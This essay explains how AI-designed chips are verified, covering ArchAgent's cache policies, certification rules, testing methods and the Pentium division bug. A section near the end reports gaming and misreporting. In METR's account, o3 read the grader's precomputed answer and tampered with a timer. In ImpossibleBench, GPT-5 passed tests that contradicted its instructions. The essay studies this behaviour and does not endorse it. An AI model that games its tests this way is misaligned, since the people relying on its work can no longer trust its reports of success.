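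Sometimes a learned computer's behavior has no original to compare it with. Rivard and colleagues spliced footage of the game Doom into desktop recordings, with an invented icon and invented double-clicks, and NeuralOS learned to launch, play and close the game. Nobody had installed Doom on the desktop it was imitating. As learned computers do more things that no earlier computer did, less of their behavior can be checked by comparison.

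Formal verification has the same difficulty, because a proof needs a precise statement and "the folder is still there" is hard to express as a formula about pixel colours. Today's proof tools can fail on a large multiplier, but a better tool might verify it because the multiplier has a specification. A better tool would not help with a learned desktop until someone wrote down what counts as correct.

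Testing can still establish a good deal, because some of the machine's tasks have exact answers. A tester can give it thousands of sums and count the errors, provided the prompts do not contain the answers. However, even a perfect score on 100 random problems would be consistent with a true error rate of about 3%.

Other tests need no answer key. The results of 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 should match, a copied file should be identical to the original, and a new folder should still exist after the user closes the window. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The NeuralOS experiment included trials without a folder, which would have exposed a network that always drew one. A tester can also repeat a session with one change. Leaving out the click, for example, would have revealed the fault with the close button.

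Replaying a computation from a saved state could help show whether a machine behaves consistently. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) reports an experiment with Cosmos3, a model that generates video of a simulated world in response to actions. Restoring the last frame and the state of the random-number generator reproduced the continuation bit for bit. The same was true of a second model after its separate memory was restored. If a neural computer allowed this, engineers could return to the moment before a failure, change one input and see what happened. Exact replay would not show that the machine's answers are correct, since a machine that wrongly answers 9 to 5 + 3 would repeat the same error.

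Engineers can verify an ordinary chip's design once for all copies, but each mortal computer would have learned something slightly different, so every unit would need the full set of tests. The results would go out of date if the unit kept learning. Nobody could make an exact copy to test to destruction, or restore a failed unit's knowledge on a new one.

Zhuge and colleagues suspect that a complete neural computer will need discrete operations and verifiable computation built into its network. This would restore some of what makes ordinary hardware checkable. If a learned machine used a conventional adder for addition, an equivalence check could verify the adder for every input. Testers would still have to measure how often the network sent the adder the right two numbers.

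## What people still supply, and whether machines could replace it

Learned computers still run on ordinary chips, and people supplied a good part of every chip described so far, though which part varied. For instance, Cheng and colleagues kept an instruction set designed by people, while Architect Labs' agents invented one for Frostbite. In principle, one project could automate every part that has been automated in any of the others. The table lists the layers of a computer from its purpose down to the factory. A layer counts as machine-produced only if a program chose its structure.

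| Layer | What machines have produced | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nothing: even for Frostbite, people chose the programs and the scoring | Somebody has to want something from the machine |
| Instruction set | Frostbite's, by its maker's account | Existing software uses other instruction sets |
| Architecture | Frostbite's, by the same account, and improvements to the Berkeley processor BOOM | Simulators are slow and often ignore size and power |
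| RTL | VerCore's and Redwood's | Checking it, more than writing it |
| Standard cells and factory design rules | Drawings of cells, but not the rules | The rules record what one factory can make |
| Layout | Nearly all of it, for decades | Factories keep their data confidential |
| Design tools | Fixes to tools that people wrote | Trust in the result |
| Firmware | Redwood's | Little, given hardware to test it on |
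| Manufacturing equipment | Nothing, though software helps to run it | Slow and expensive physical experiments |

Frostbite reaches higher up the table than any other machine-generated design, but only in simulation. In the row for cells, programs can draw the cells, but they follow design rules that still come from the factory. These rules set limits such as the narrowest wire the factory can print and the smallest gap between two wires. In 2021 Haoxing Ren and Matthew Fojtik of Nvidia reported that, for over 90% of the single-row cells in an industrial library, their program's versions were as small as the existing ones or smaller.

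### A cache policy in two days

Architecture looks like a layer where people might remain necessary for a long time, because it depends more on ideas than on calculation. The best-documented attempt to automate it concerns one small part of a processor, the cache replacement policy. A cache has room for only some of a program's data, so when it is full and new data arrives, this policy determines what the hardware discards.

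When a cache is full, a common rule is to discard the block that the program used least recently. Suppose a cache holds two blocks and a program reads A, B, C, A, B, C. This rule discards each block just before the program needs it again, so none of the six reads finds its block in the cache. The ideal rule discards the block that the program will need furthest in the future, and two of the six reads would then find their block in the cache. But future reads aren't known in advance, so practical rules have to rely on predictions.

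In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models write such policies as code for ChampSim, a processor simulator that researchers use in design competitions. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that also simplified an arithmetic circuit, ran the search and scored each policy by how many instructions the simulated processor completed per tick. On SPEC 2006, a set of programs that researchers have studied for years, the search took 18 days to beat the best human policy, Mockingjay, by 0.9%. On recordings of Google's data-centre programs, it took two days to beat the best earlier policy by 5.3%.

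The larger gain came where people had done less work. Mockingjay does well on SPEC, but on the Google programs with prefetching enabled it was 9.5% slower than the simple least-recently-used rule. Gupta and colleagues estimate that their system reached its SPEC results three to five times faster than people developed the earlier policies. That comparison favors the system, because the system started from Mockingjay's source code.

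Engineers can explain the winning policies. Most of the gain on SPEC came from two additions, a two-bit counter on each block that protects frequently used data and a rule that admits new data more cautiously when the cache is missing a lot. The faster of the two policies for Google's programs dropped the main parts of Mockingjay and resembles SHiP, an older human policy, except that it learns at every access instead of waiting until it discards a block. Explaining the policies took human effort, though. Gupta and colleagues penalised long code, partly to keep the policies intelligible, and then switched the additions on one by one to see which helped. They expect this kind of work to remain a bottleneck.

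People also supplied the prompt, the background literature, the 48-kilobyte storage limit, the test programs and the score. They checked by hand that the final policies, which exist only as simulator code, could be built as hardware.

One early result shows why the checking mattered. A policy called Policy12 appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4% by keeping certain writes out of the cache, which ChampSim does not support. Those writes should have gone to main memory, but they were lost, which saved a lot of time. ChampSim contained a check against this, but the compiler had removed it to make the simulator faster. On a real chip, a program that computed 5 + 3 and saved the 8 could later have read back whatever was in memory before. The simulator could not detect the error because it replays recorded memory accesses and never computes the 8.

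The follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), dealt with prefetchers, which fetch data before a program asks for it. In under two months, the team designed prefetchers for three levels of cache that beat the hand-designed winner of a 2026 competition by 0.3%. The original system had struggled to search all three levels at once, so the researchers had it improve one level at a time, starting nearest the processor, before it adjusted them together. ChampSim cannot measure how much hardware a design needs, so each candidate had to include a function that reported its storage. The researchers told the model in the prompt to report it truthfully, and they checked the winning candidate's figure by hand.

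In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Sagar Karandikar of Berkeley, who worked on both systems, called the first a "first sign of life" for language models that design new logic. He added that "there is still a lot of human guidance", with people doing the high-level thinking and the model developing the details. The second system's main advance supports his point, because it was a better way for people to organise the search.

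His colleague Borivoje Nikolić thinks AI may avoid a habit of human engineers, who tend to assume that the old arrangement is still close to the best when they move a design to a new manufacturing process. ArchAgent is weak evidence for this. It abandoned most of Mockingjay when doing so improved its score, but its prompts were full of earlier human work. Nikolić also observed that industry mostly uses AI to make the same things more cheaply, while academics are more interested in discoveries.

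Igor Markov, a longtime design automation researcher, thinks the difficulty lies in defining the request. If someone asks a model for the best AI chip without formally defining "best", he told Tom's Hardware, "You will play whack-a-mole." With Policy12, for example, the researchers wanted a faster processor that still worked, but their score measured only speed.

### Why companies want to remove people

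Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million and the design time for the most advanced processes at 18 to 36 months. Labour accounts for 50 to 70% of the cost, or roughly $300–455 million. Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive and has reason to make the problem look large, but even half that labour cost would be a strong motive to automate.

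Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who helped create AlphaChip at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence. At its launch, the company promised to speed up every stage of chip design and to set up a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). In a funding announcement the next month, it gave its eventual aim as "to use AI to design its own silicon substrate" (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026). It has raised $335 million.

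Goldie argues that fast design would change which chips get made. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), she said a company has to be very selective if a design takes a year or two, but can make special chips for spacecraft or virtual reality if it takes a week. She also expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and doesn't want to meet it with 10,000 times as many data centres. Ricursive optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, and the founders say this produces wavy layouts. AlphaChip had already produced a doughnut-shaped layout that surprised engineers and worked better.

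The factory limits how much a one-week design would speed up the loop. If a chip now takes 18 to 36 months to design and three or four months to make, cutting the design to a week would make that stage about 80 to 160 times faster, but the finished chip would arrive only about five to twelve times sooner. That would still be a very large speedup, and it would make the factory the next thing to automate.

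It is less clear how much of the process Ricursive covers. etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that the company's software takes over after the specification, architecture, RTL and verification are finished, so others do most of the work in the upper half of the table. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmarks in January 2026. It has since released Ripple-65B, a general version of the model inside its design platform. The results in DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* are for coding tasks, so they don't establish how well the model designs chips.

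The history of the field offers a better argument for full automation. Markov recalled that people once regarded routing wires as a distinctly human skill and logic synthesis as too abstract for a machine. Both are now routinely automated, and he sees no reason for the process to stop. But engineers could define a good answer to these tasks precisely, as a short wire or an equivalent circuit, before anyone wrote a program to find it, and they cannot do that for the tasks that remain.

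Where people can define a good answer, the machine may contribute speed more than insight. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that human designers could have found all of the AI's optimisations in the Jalapeño chip, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, a blog post that draws on his interview with Business Insider. One was already about twentieth on an engineer's list.

### Old software and real factories

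Existing programs can't run on a new instruction set until someone recompiles or translates them. Even a small addition to an old instruction set can depend on a new compiler. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents add three published RISC-V extensions to the BOOM processor. One of them, Zicond, cost $5.11 in model fees and made the SPEC programs 3.5% faster overall, but only with a very recent compiler, because earlier versions never produce the new instructions. People had written the specification of each extension, and the team did not use AI in the verification.

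This obstacle is real but temporary. In 2020 Apple began moving its Mac computers from Intel's instruction set to Arm's and supplied a translator for old programs. AI that writes good compilers would make such moves easier. The old instruction set would still be needed, though, because it defines what the original program did, and a translator is correct only if the translated program does the same. So a machine-designed computer that ran today's software would depend on a human specification, even if none of its circuits followed one.

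Physical data is harder to replace. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues asked an agent to shorten BOOM's critical path, using an open description of a 130-nanometre process. For $202 in model fees, the agent raised the estimated clock rate from about 47 to 95 MHz, while instructions per tick fell by about 3%. The researchers then synthesised each version for a commercial 16-nanometre process, without showing the agent the results. For that process, the first change improved the critical path by about 70% and none of the later ones helped.

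The agent could not learn this because the factory's data is confidential and the team could not give it to a public model. A factory could solve that problem by running a model on its own premises. But the data comes from making and measuring test chips, and a model could not work out how fast a particular transistor switches by reasoning about RTL. Robots could eventually replace the people who make these measurements, but the measurements would still be necessary.

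In manufacturing, software already does a great deal within machines that people designed. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* describes Nvidia's cuLitho, which helps calculate the patterns on the masks used to print chips. According to the post, 500 GPU servers replace 40,000 conventional ones, and a mask that took two weeks to process now takes a night. The post stresses that cuLitho mainly moves existing calculations to faster processors. Other programs distinguish real defects from noise in images of wafers. Neither kind of program designs lithography machines. To design one, a program would have to build and test physical parts, which takes far longer than running a simulation.

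### What certifiers ask for

An aircraft maker also has to convince a regulator that its chips do what they should. It usually follows DO-254, an industry standard from 2000, and the American regulator the FAA's guidance on it, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). The FAA describes correct and complete requirements as the "cornerstone" of the process. For the two most critical grades of hardware, it expects an independent check of the requirements and a review that traces the detailed design back to them.

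Readable RTL such as VerCore's could pass that review, whoever wrote it, if the requirements were good enough. The core that Cheng and colleagues generated would have trouble, because an engineer could trace most of its four million gates only to a requirement as general as "implement RISC-V". Thompson's tone detector would fail, because the FAA expects companies to verify timing across variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacture, and the detector faltered at 43°C.

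In some respects the rules suit machine design well. A company that independently checks all of an automated tool's output does not have to study the tool's known faults, so nobody has to understand the AI that designed a circuit. The FAA also asks for less documentation when a device is simple enough for tests and analysis to cover all foreseeable conditions. An adder with a strange arrangement of carries might qualify on its own, but a whole processor would not.

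Companies may also propose an entirely different method. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), the European counterpart, allows this if the method ensures an equivalent level of safety. A company with a complete proof of an unexplained circuit could try to argue that the proof ensures this, but it would still need requirements to prove the circuit against.

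ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, has a similar structure. It requires engineers to trace safety requirements through the design and the tests. It also grades each software tool by whether the tool could introduce or miss an error and how likely another step is to catch that error. A carmaker could therefore use an AI design tool it didn't fully trust, as long as it had strong independent checks.

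EUROCAE, a European standards body, says the task of its working group WG-114 is to prepare standards for aeronautical systems that implement AI. An ordinary flight-control chip designed by AI contains no AI, so it fits more naturally under the hardware and tool rules. One principle in the FAA's AI safety roadmap applies both to systems that contain AI and to chips designed by it: treat AI as a tool, not a human, and assign responsibility clearly. A company that followed this principle could not name a design agent as responsible for a chip.

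None of these rules requires a person to write the requirements. An AI system could draft them, and a second one could look for gaps. Aviation already accepts tools in place of people for some work on software. *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from the American industry body AIA, describes the standard for qualifying such tools as assurance that they perform as well as a human. But somebody has to sign for the result and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

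### Which parts have to stay human

People remain in most rows of the table because replacing them is still expensive or because nobody has a good enough check on the replacement. The clearest cases are RTL, firmware, layout and cell drawing. Architecture is becoming another, at least for parts with a measurable goal, and design tools could too if someone solved the problem of trust. An instruction set doesn't need a human author either, but old software will keep the existing ones in use as references for a long time.

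Factory data has to come from the physical world, but people don't have to collect it. A factory could build its own test chips, measure them and revise its own design rules without people. Such a factory is a long way off for engineering reasons.

A program can write a specification and even propose what a machine should be for, but if people are going to rely on the machine, the specification has to match what they want. Goldie leaves purpose to people. She expects AI-designed chips to free them to develop applications and explore new uses, according to Cadena 3's *Ricursive Intelligence apuesta por chips diseñados por IA*. The specification can ignore what people want only if no person has a stake in the result. AI systems might one day build machines solely for other AI systems, and those machines could have purposes that no human chose, but people affected by them would still want to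 know what the machines did.

The human share could become very small. VerCore began with a 219-word request, and a later system might need only ten words. But a shorter request leaves more for the machine to decide, and some of those decisions depend on facts about the user. For example, a four-bit adder can represent numbers only up to 15, so the design has to settle what happens when it adds 15 + 1. It could drop the carry and return 0, as RISC-V's add instruction does at its own limit. It could stay at 15, which is usually better for sound, where a jump to 0 would make an audible click. Or it could report an error, which an accountant would prefer. All three circuits fit the request "add two numbers", and a proof could show that any of them works as designed. A program might choose the right one from context, but it would have to ask the user to be sure.

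## How engineers test chip designs

Once designers have decided what a chip should do with 15 + 1, engineers have to check that it does. They try to do this early, because a mistake that reaches the factory can mean months of delay and a new set of masks, the plates used to print each layer of the chip. Wong and colleagues put the cost of one set for an advanced process at tens of millions of dollars.

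### Simulation against a reference model

Suppose the chip is a RISC-V processor with a divider. Engineers first simulate its RTL in software. In a directed test, an engineer picks the inputs and works out the right answer. For example, 8 ÷ 2 should give 4, −7 ÷ 2 should give −3 because RISC-V rounds towards zero, and 5 ÷ 0 should give −1 because RISC-V specifies that result instead of an error. Directed tests catch the mistakes the engineer thought of.

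Random tests can catch others. In the standard setup that Wong and colleagues describe, one program generates operations at random, another turns them into signals on the design's inputs, a third records what comes out, and a fourth compares this with the output of a reference model. The engineer limits the inputs to legal ones and can make some values more common. A random 64-bit divisor is zero only once in 2<sup>64</sup> draws, so a sensible engineer would have the generator pick zero far more often. The full set of tests for a complex chip has tens of thousands of cases and takes thousands of processor-hours.

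Simulation lets engineers inspect any signal on any clock tick, which makes mistakes easy to trace. But it can't cover every case. At a billion tests a second, trying every pair of 16-bit numbers takes about four seconds, and every pair of 32-bit numbers takes 585 years. The 2<sup>128</sup> pairs of 64-bit numbers would take 10<sup>22</sup> years, and even a million computers working together would need several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

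Besides the operands, engineers have to account for what a processor has stored, because that also affects what it does next. Reddi and Tschand, in *Week 13*, part of a course on AI and hardware design, consider a simple processor with 32 registers of 32 bits and one kilobyte of cache. Those parts alone hold 9,216 bits and have 2<sup>9216</sup> possible states, a number with 2,775 digits. A reference model also leaves out some of a processor's behavior. Spike, for instance, doesn't count ticks, so it could not expose the inefficient versions of VerCore.

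### Coverage

Engineers can't test everything, so they use coverage to help decide when to stop. For code coverage, simulators automatically record which lines of RTL have run, which branches the design has taken, and which signals have switched between 0 and 1. For functional coverage, engineers list situations that they want the tests to reach, such as an interrupt that arrives while a buffer is full. According to Wong and colleagues, engineers cover 90% of the test cases quickly, but the rest can take weeks of specially written tests. When the design meets its coverage goals and has no serious open bugs, the company freezes the RTL.

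Coverage exposes gaps in the tests. If no test has divided by zero, the line that handles zero will show up as unused. But if the designer forgot about zero, there is no such line, and the tests can cover 100% of the code without revealing the omission. A functional list would catch it only if the list's writer had thought of zero.

### Emulation on FPGAs

Some mistakes appear only when real software runs for a long time. To find them before manufacture, engineers emulate the chip by loading its RTL onto large arrays of FPGAs. Wong and colleagues give a typical speed of 50 MHz, about 1,000 times faster than simulation. At that speed, one second of a 3 GHz chip's operation takes a minute to emulate, compared with nearly 17 hours in simulation. That is fast enough to start Linux, run the firmware and test the drivers, so engineers can catch faults in how hardware and software work together.

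In 2026 Siemens, which sells such systems, announced that it and Nvidia had run tens of trillions of clock ticks of an Nvidia design in a few days. It claims that older methods can run at most a few billion in a practical time. But in ordinary use, a 3 GHz chip gets through 30 trillion ticks in under three hours. Engineers also see less of what happens inside the design than in simulation, and they can miss a wrong value that never affects a program's output. Because the FPGAs have their own wiring and clock, emulation reveals little about whether the real chip will be fast enough.

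### Timing and layout checks

Engineers check timing separately, using static timing analysis, which needs no test inputs. A program adds up the delays of the gates and wires along each path between two registers and checks that the signal arrives in time for the next clock tick. It repeats this for fast and slow transistors, high and low voltage, and hot and cold conditions. Wong and colleagues give the example of a chip with a 0.75-volt supply that has to work at voltages 10% above and below that.

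Other programs check that the shapes in the layout follow the factory's rules, that the wiring matches the netlist, and that enough current reaches every part of the chip. These tools catch slow paths, short circuits and missing connections. They don't catch wrong answers, because a divider that returns 5 for 8 ÷ 2 can pass all these checks.

They also depend on how well the factory's data describe real silicon and whether the engineers left enough margin. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock rate because of a weakness in the layout. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which is mainly about a later bug, says that Intel sold the bad chips with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY".

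### Factory tests and first silicon

Manufacturers test every chip for manufacturing defects. Before the chip is made, design software links its registers into long chains. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into the chains, runs the chip briefly, shifts the result out and compares it with the correct one. A program chooses the patterns by working out from the netlist how each possible defect would change the result. For example, if a flaw holds the carry output of a full adder at 0, the inputs 1, 1 and 0 will expose it because the carry should be 1, but the inputs 0, 0 and 1 won't because the carry should be 0 anyway.

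The expected results come from the netlist, so a chip that reproduces a mistake in the design will pass. The test patterns can also miss a defect that appears only with certain data or after hours of heat. Manufacturers therefore run some chips hot to make the weak ones fail, typically for 72 to 168 hours, and for up to 1,000 hours for chips used in cars and aircraft.

Engineers mount the first chips from the factory on special boards and try to start them. They can now run real software at full speed, at operating temperature and with real memory, which reveals all kinds of mistakes. But they can no longer look at any signal, only at those they arranged in advance to bring out. To try a repair, they can cut and add tiny wires on a chip with a beam of ions. If the repair works, they send the factory a new version, which chip makers call a stepping. A small change to the wiring turns version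 A0 into A1, and a larger one turns it into B0. Intel's Sapphire Rapids processor reached E5.

### How much testing costs and how often it fails

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey chip engineers about verification every two years. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, verification takes up roughly half of project time, and most projects are late. Wong and colleagues write that it can take up to 70% of total effort, depending on the design.

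First-silicon success means that the first version of a chip from the factory is good enough to go into production. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents on chip projects achieved it, down from 14.4% in 2024. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster said the rate had already fallen from a historical level of around 30% to 24%, and then to 14%.

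Those older figures are hard to compare with the new ones because in 2024 Siemens changed how it recruits participants. The latest drop is better evidence, as both surveys used the same method. But only 320 of the 604 participants worked on chips of this kind (the rest worked on FPGAs), so 5% amounts to about 16 people. Makers of processors and AI accelerators were also especially well represented, and Siemens sells verification tools. Foster warns that the data do not show a single cause. He suspects that engineers have more to check, since firmware, security, power and clocking now contribute to failures alongside logic errors. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail as products because of how their parts interact, even though every block is correct, coverage is complete and the software starts in emulation.

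A second stepping is expensive, but it means that the engineers found the problem before customers did. Intel's most famous mistake got past them.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided faster than its predecessor because it worked out two bits of the answer at a time. At each step it looked up the next digit in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative digits let later steps correct a guess that was slightly too high. In decimal, one could start 87 ÷ 3 with a 3 in the tens place, find that 3 × 30 = 90 is 3 too high, and write −1 as the next digit, which gives 30 − 1 = 29.

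This works only if each guess is close. The Pentium used base four, so the digits after a given one can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, or two-thirds of a unit. Five of the table's 2,048 cells held 0 where they should have held 2, and no later digits could make up the difference. In the best-known example, the Pentium gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

Intel blamed a script that failed to copy some table entries into the chip. Ken Shirriff, who writes about the insides of old chips, examined the table under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* and found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries follow a misplaced boundary line, so he thinks the mistake was mathematical. Intel's own staff found the bug in the spring of 1994 and quietly corrected later chips. That October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that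 his Pentiums got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong while his older computers got it right. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel offered in December to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

Coverage would not have helped much. Pratt (2005) points out in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that engineers who believe a table entry can never be reached won't write a test for it or count it as a gap. He thinks random tests have a better chance. About one random division in nine billion gives a wrong result, so by the 3/n rule, 27 billion random divisions would have had a 95% chance of exposing the bug. Pratt equates nine billion divisions with 75 minutes of a Pentium's time, so the test would have taken less than four hours on an early chip, with another processor to supply the right answers. In simulation, at 50,000 ticks a second and 34 ticks per division, it would take one computer about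 seven months. Intel later ran more than a trillion test cases, according to Microprocessor Report (1994). At the published error rate, about 114 of them would have gone wrong.

A tester who understood the divider could have found the bug much sooner. Edelman (1997) proves that every divisor at risk has six ones in a row, in the fifth to tenth places after the binary point. Subtracting a millionth from a whole number produces long runs of ones. When Pratt divided small whole numbers altered this way, about one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million, more than twenty million times the rate for random numbers.

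Intel and IBM disagreed about how much the bug mattered because they assumed different data. Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which made a competing processor, suggested once every few days. An error rate for random inputs is of very little use to people whose own inputs aren't random.

Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler found a way to avoid the Pentium's division bug in software, although Reddi and Tschand write that no software patch could fix the chip. Before dividing, the program checked for a risky divisor and, if it found one, multiplied both numbers by a constant. But every program had to include the check, and the method was possible only because people had worked out which divisors were risky.

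### Chips that give wrong answers in silence

The Pentium bug was in the design, so every copy had it. Some chips with a correct design pass the factory's tests but still compute wrongly without any warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and two large companies described it in 2021.

At Facebook, now Meta, Harish Dattatraya Dixit and colleagues traced missing files to a single processor core. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* explains that the software for unpacking files had to calculate their sizes, and this core sometimes got a size of zero. It calculated the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 instead of 156, although it handled 1.1<sup>52</sup> correctly. The company had found hundreds of such processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

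In *Cores that don't count*, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One faulty core made a consistent mistake in AES encryption. Decrypting the data on the same core reversed the mistake and recovered the original text, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. A test that encrypted and decrypted data only on that core would therefore have passed.

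Later studies have found the problem elsewhere. Shaobu Wang and colleagues (2023) examined more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that 3.61 in 10,000 were faulty in this way. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 and attributed six to silent corruption, counting only the cases it noticed. In 2025 its engineers estimated the rate at roughly one device in a thousand.

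Data-centre operators find bad processors by running the same calculations on many machines and looking for one that gives a different answer. They don't need to understand the circuit, so the method would work equally well for a chip that no person designed. It can't reveal a design bug, though, because every chip with that design has it. Pentiums with the division bug, for example, would all have given the same wrong answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727.

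### Which checks need someone who understands the design

Much of the testing described so far treats the chip as a sealed box or a list of gates. Other tests depend on someone who knows how the design works.

| Task | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with a reference model | The specification, which the model contains |
| Generating legal random inputs | The rules of the chip's inputs |
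| Measuring code coverage | Nothing, because software does the counting |
| Timing, layout and factory tests | Nothing about function, if the circuit follows the usual clocking rules |
| Listing situations for functional coverage | Which buffers, counters and states the design has |
| Choosing corner cases | The specification for some, the internal method for others |
| Choosing signals to observe, finding faults and repairing them | What each part is for |

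Engineers can test a readable machine-generated design such as VerCore as they would a colleague's, because they can list its buffers and pipeline stages. For the core that Cheng and colleagues generated from examples, testers could compare its behaviour with a reference model, and the factory could test each copy for defects. But nobody could write a condition such as "the buffer is full when an interrupt arrives" for logic with no recognisable buffer. Software could report that a certain gate had never switched, but an engineer would not know whether this mattered or which program would make it switch.

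The most serious loss would be knowing which corner cases to test. The specification supplies some of them, such as division by zero. Others depend on the method the circuit uses, and an unfamiliar divider would have its own error-prone inputs, perhaps with no pattern as simple as a row of ones. Tim Coe, an engineer at another company, worked out the Pentium's faulty table entries from its wrong answers, but he could do so because he recognised a published division method. If the method had been unfamiliar, he would have had only the wrong answers to work from.

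Random testing can make up for some of this. Flavien Solt and colleagues at ETH Zurich built *Cascade* (2024), a tool that writes long random RISC-V programs in which each jump depends on earlier results. If the processor makes a mistake, the program usually jumps to the wrong place and never finishes, so the tester doesn't have to watch any internal signals. They found 37 new bugs in five processors. Cascade then cut each failing program down to the few instructions that caused the failure, which is part of the debugging an engineer would otherwise do.

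A company might even skip finding the cause of a failure, because Cheng and colleagues' program repairs a failing core by extending its diagram until the test passes. This fixes the failure that the test exposed, but an engineer who understood the cause could also look for the same mistake elsewhere. Intel did this when it filled all the unused cells of the Pentium's table with 2 instead of correcting only five. The new table was simpler and used about a third fewer rows.

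### When one model writes both the design and its tests

Companies usually give the design and its tests to different engineers, so that one person's misunderstanding doesn't end up in both. Reddi and Tschand point out that this protection may disappear if a language model writes both. Passing the tests would then show only that the model's design was consistent with its own tests.

For example, 5 ÷ 0 is −1 on RISC-V but 0 on Arm. A model that confused the two could write a RISC-V divider that returns 0 and a test that checks for 0. The test would pass and coverage would be complete, but the chip would be wrong. Spike, which people wrote from the RISC-V manual, returns −1, so comparing the chip with Spike would expose the mistake the first time a program divided by zero.

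Suppose a specification has 100 requirements and the designer misreads ten. If an independent tester also misreads ten at random, they will have about one mistake in common, and the tests can expose the designer's other nine. If the tester makes the same ten mistakes as the designer, the tests expose none. The tester is equally careful in both cases, but the second test report looks better because every test passes.

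Reddi and Tschand recommend using different models for the two jobs, but they offer no measurements. The available evidence suggests that this helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers, but the more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

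People working separately make the same mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program independently and ran each version on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than chance would predict. Some parts of a problem are hard, and independent programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Separate human teams are therefore a weaker safeguard than chip companies might assume, though still better than one author checking its own work.

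Agents can also satisfy a test without doing the task, even when they have not misread anything. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a GPU. The model's program searched the computer's memory for the right answer, which the grading software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. METR found this sort of behaviour in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks.

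Ziqian Zhong and colleagues measured it more directly in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. Hiding the tests cut the rate to almost zero, which supports the Berkeley team's decision to hide theirs from the agents that improved BOOM.

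In chip design, a cache policy called Policy12 scored well by losing data. This could happen without any model intending it, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep a design that wins by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

An independent reference model exposes the misreading, provided that other people wrote it and its users have already found many of its faults. The agent must also have no access to the reference model, because it could copy the answers, as o3's program did from METR's grader. Even a good reference model doesn't choose the test inputs. Spike gives the right result for every division, including division by zero, but a tester who never divides by zero won't see that result, and an agent that omitted this case from the design may also omit it from the tests. Random programs from a separate tool would give some protection.

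Much of the industry already uses AI for this work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using it beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse coverage. Only 9.0% have integrated it broadly, and trust is one of the main obstacles. Braun's *KI darf in der Chip-Verifikation nie das letzte Wort haben* (2026) reports that a panel of executives at a Siemens conference in Munich agreed that AI should make verification engineers faster but never replace them. The principle is sensible, but a person who approves a page of passed tests adds little without also checking where the expected answers came from.

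A new instruction set such as Frostbite's has no reference simulator like Spike, but a company can still use old computers as a reference by running the same program on both machines. If Frostbite and a laptop sort a million lists and the results differ, something is wrong with the chip, the compiler or the laptop, and engineers will suspect the new machine. They don't need to know how Frostbite works to make this comparison, and Frostbite's agents had no part in designing the laptop. But the comparison only tests what the old programs do. It will miss faults in instructions that no translated program uses, and mistakes on lists that nobody thinks to sort.

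## Proving a design correct without understanding it

A formal proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thinks to test. The software that searches for the proof works directly on the gates, so it could in principle prove a design correct even if nobody can explain how the design works. But a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and large proofs have usually needed help from people who knew the design.

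### Asking a solver where two adders disagree

Equivalence checking is the easiest kind of proof to automate. Take two full adders, each with inputs a, b and c. The first is the textbook design, whose sum is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1 and whose carry is 1 when at least two are. The second compares a with b. If they are equal, its sum is c and its carry is a. If they differ, its sum is the opposite of c and its carry is c.

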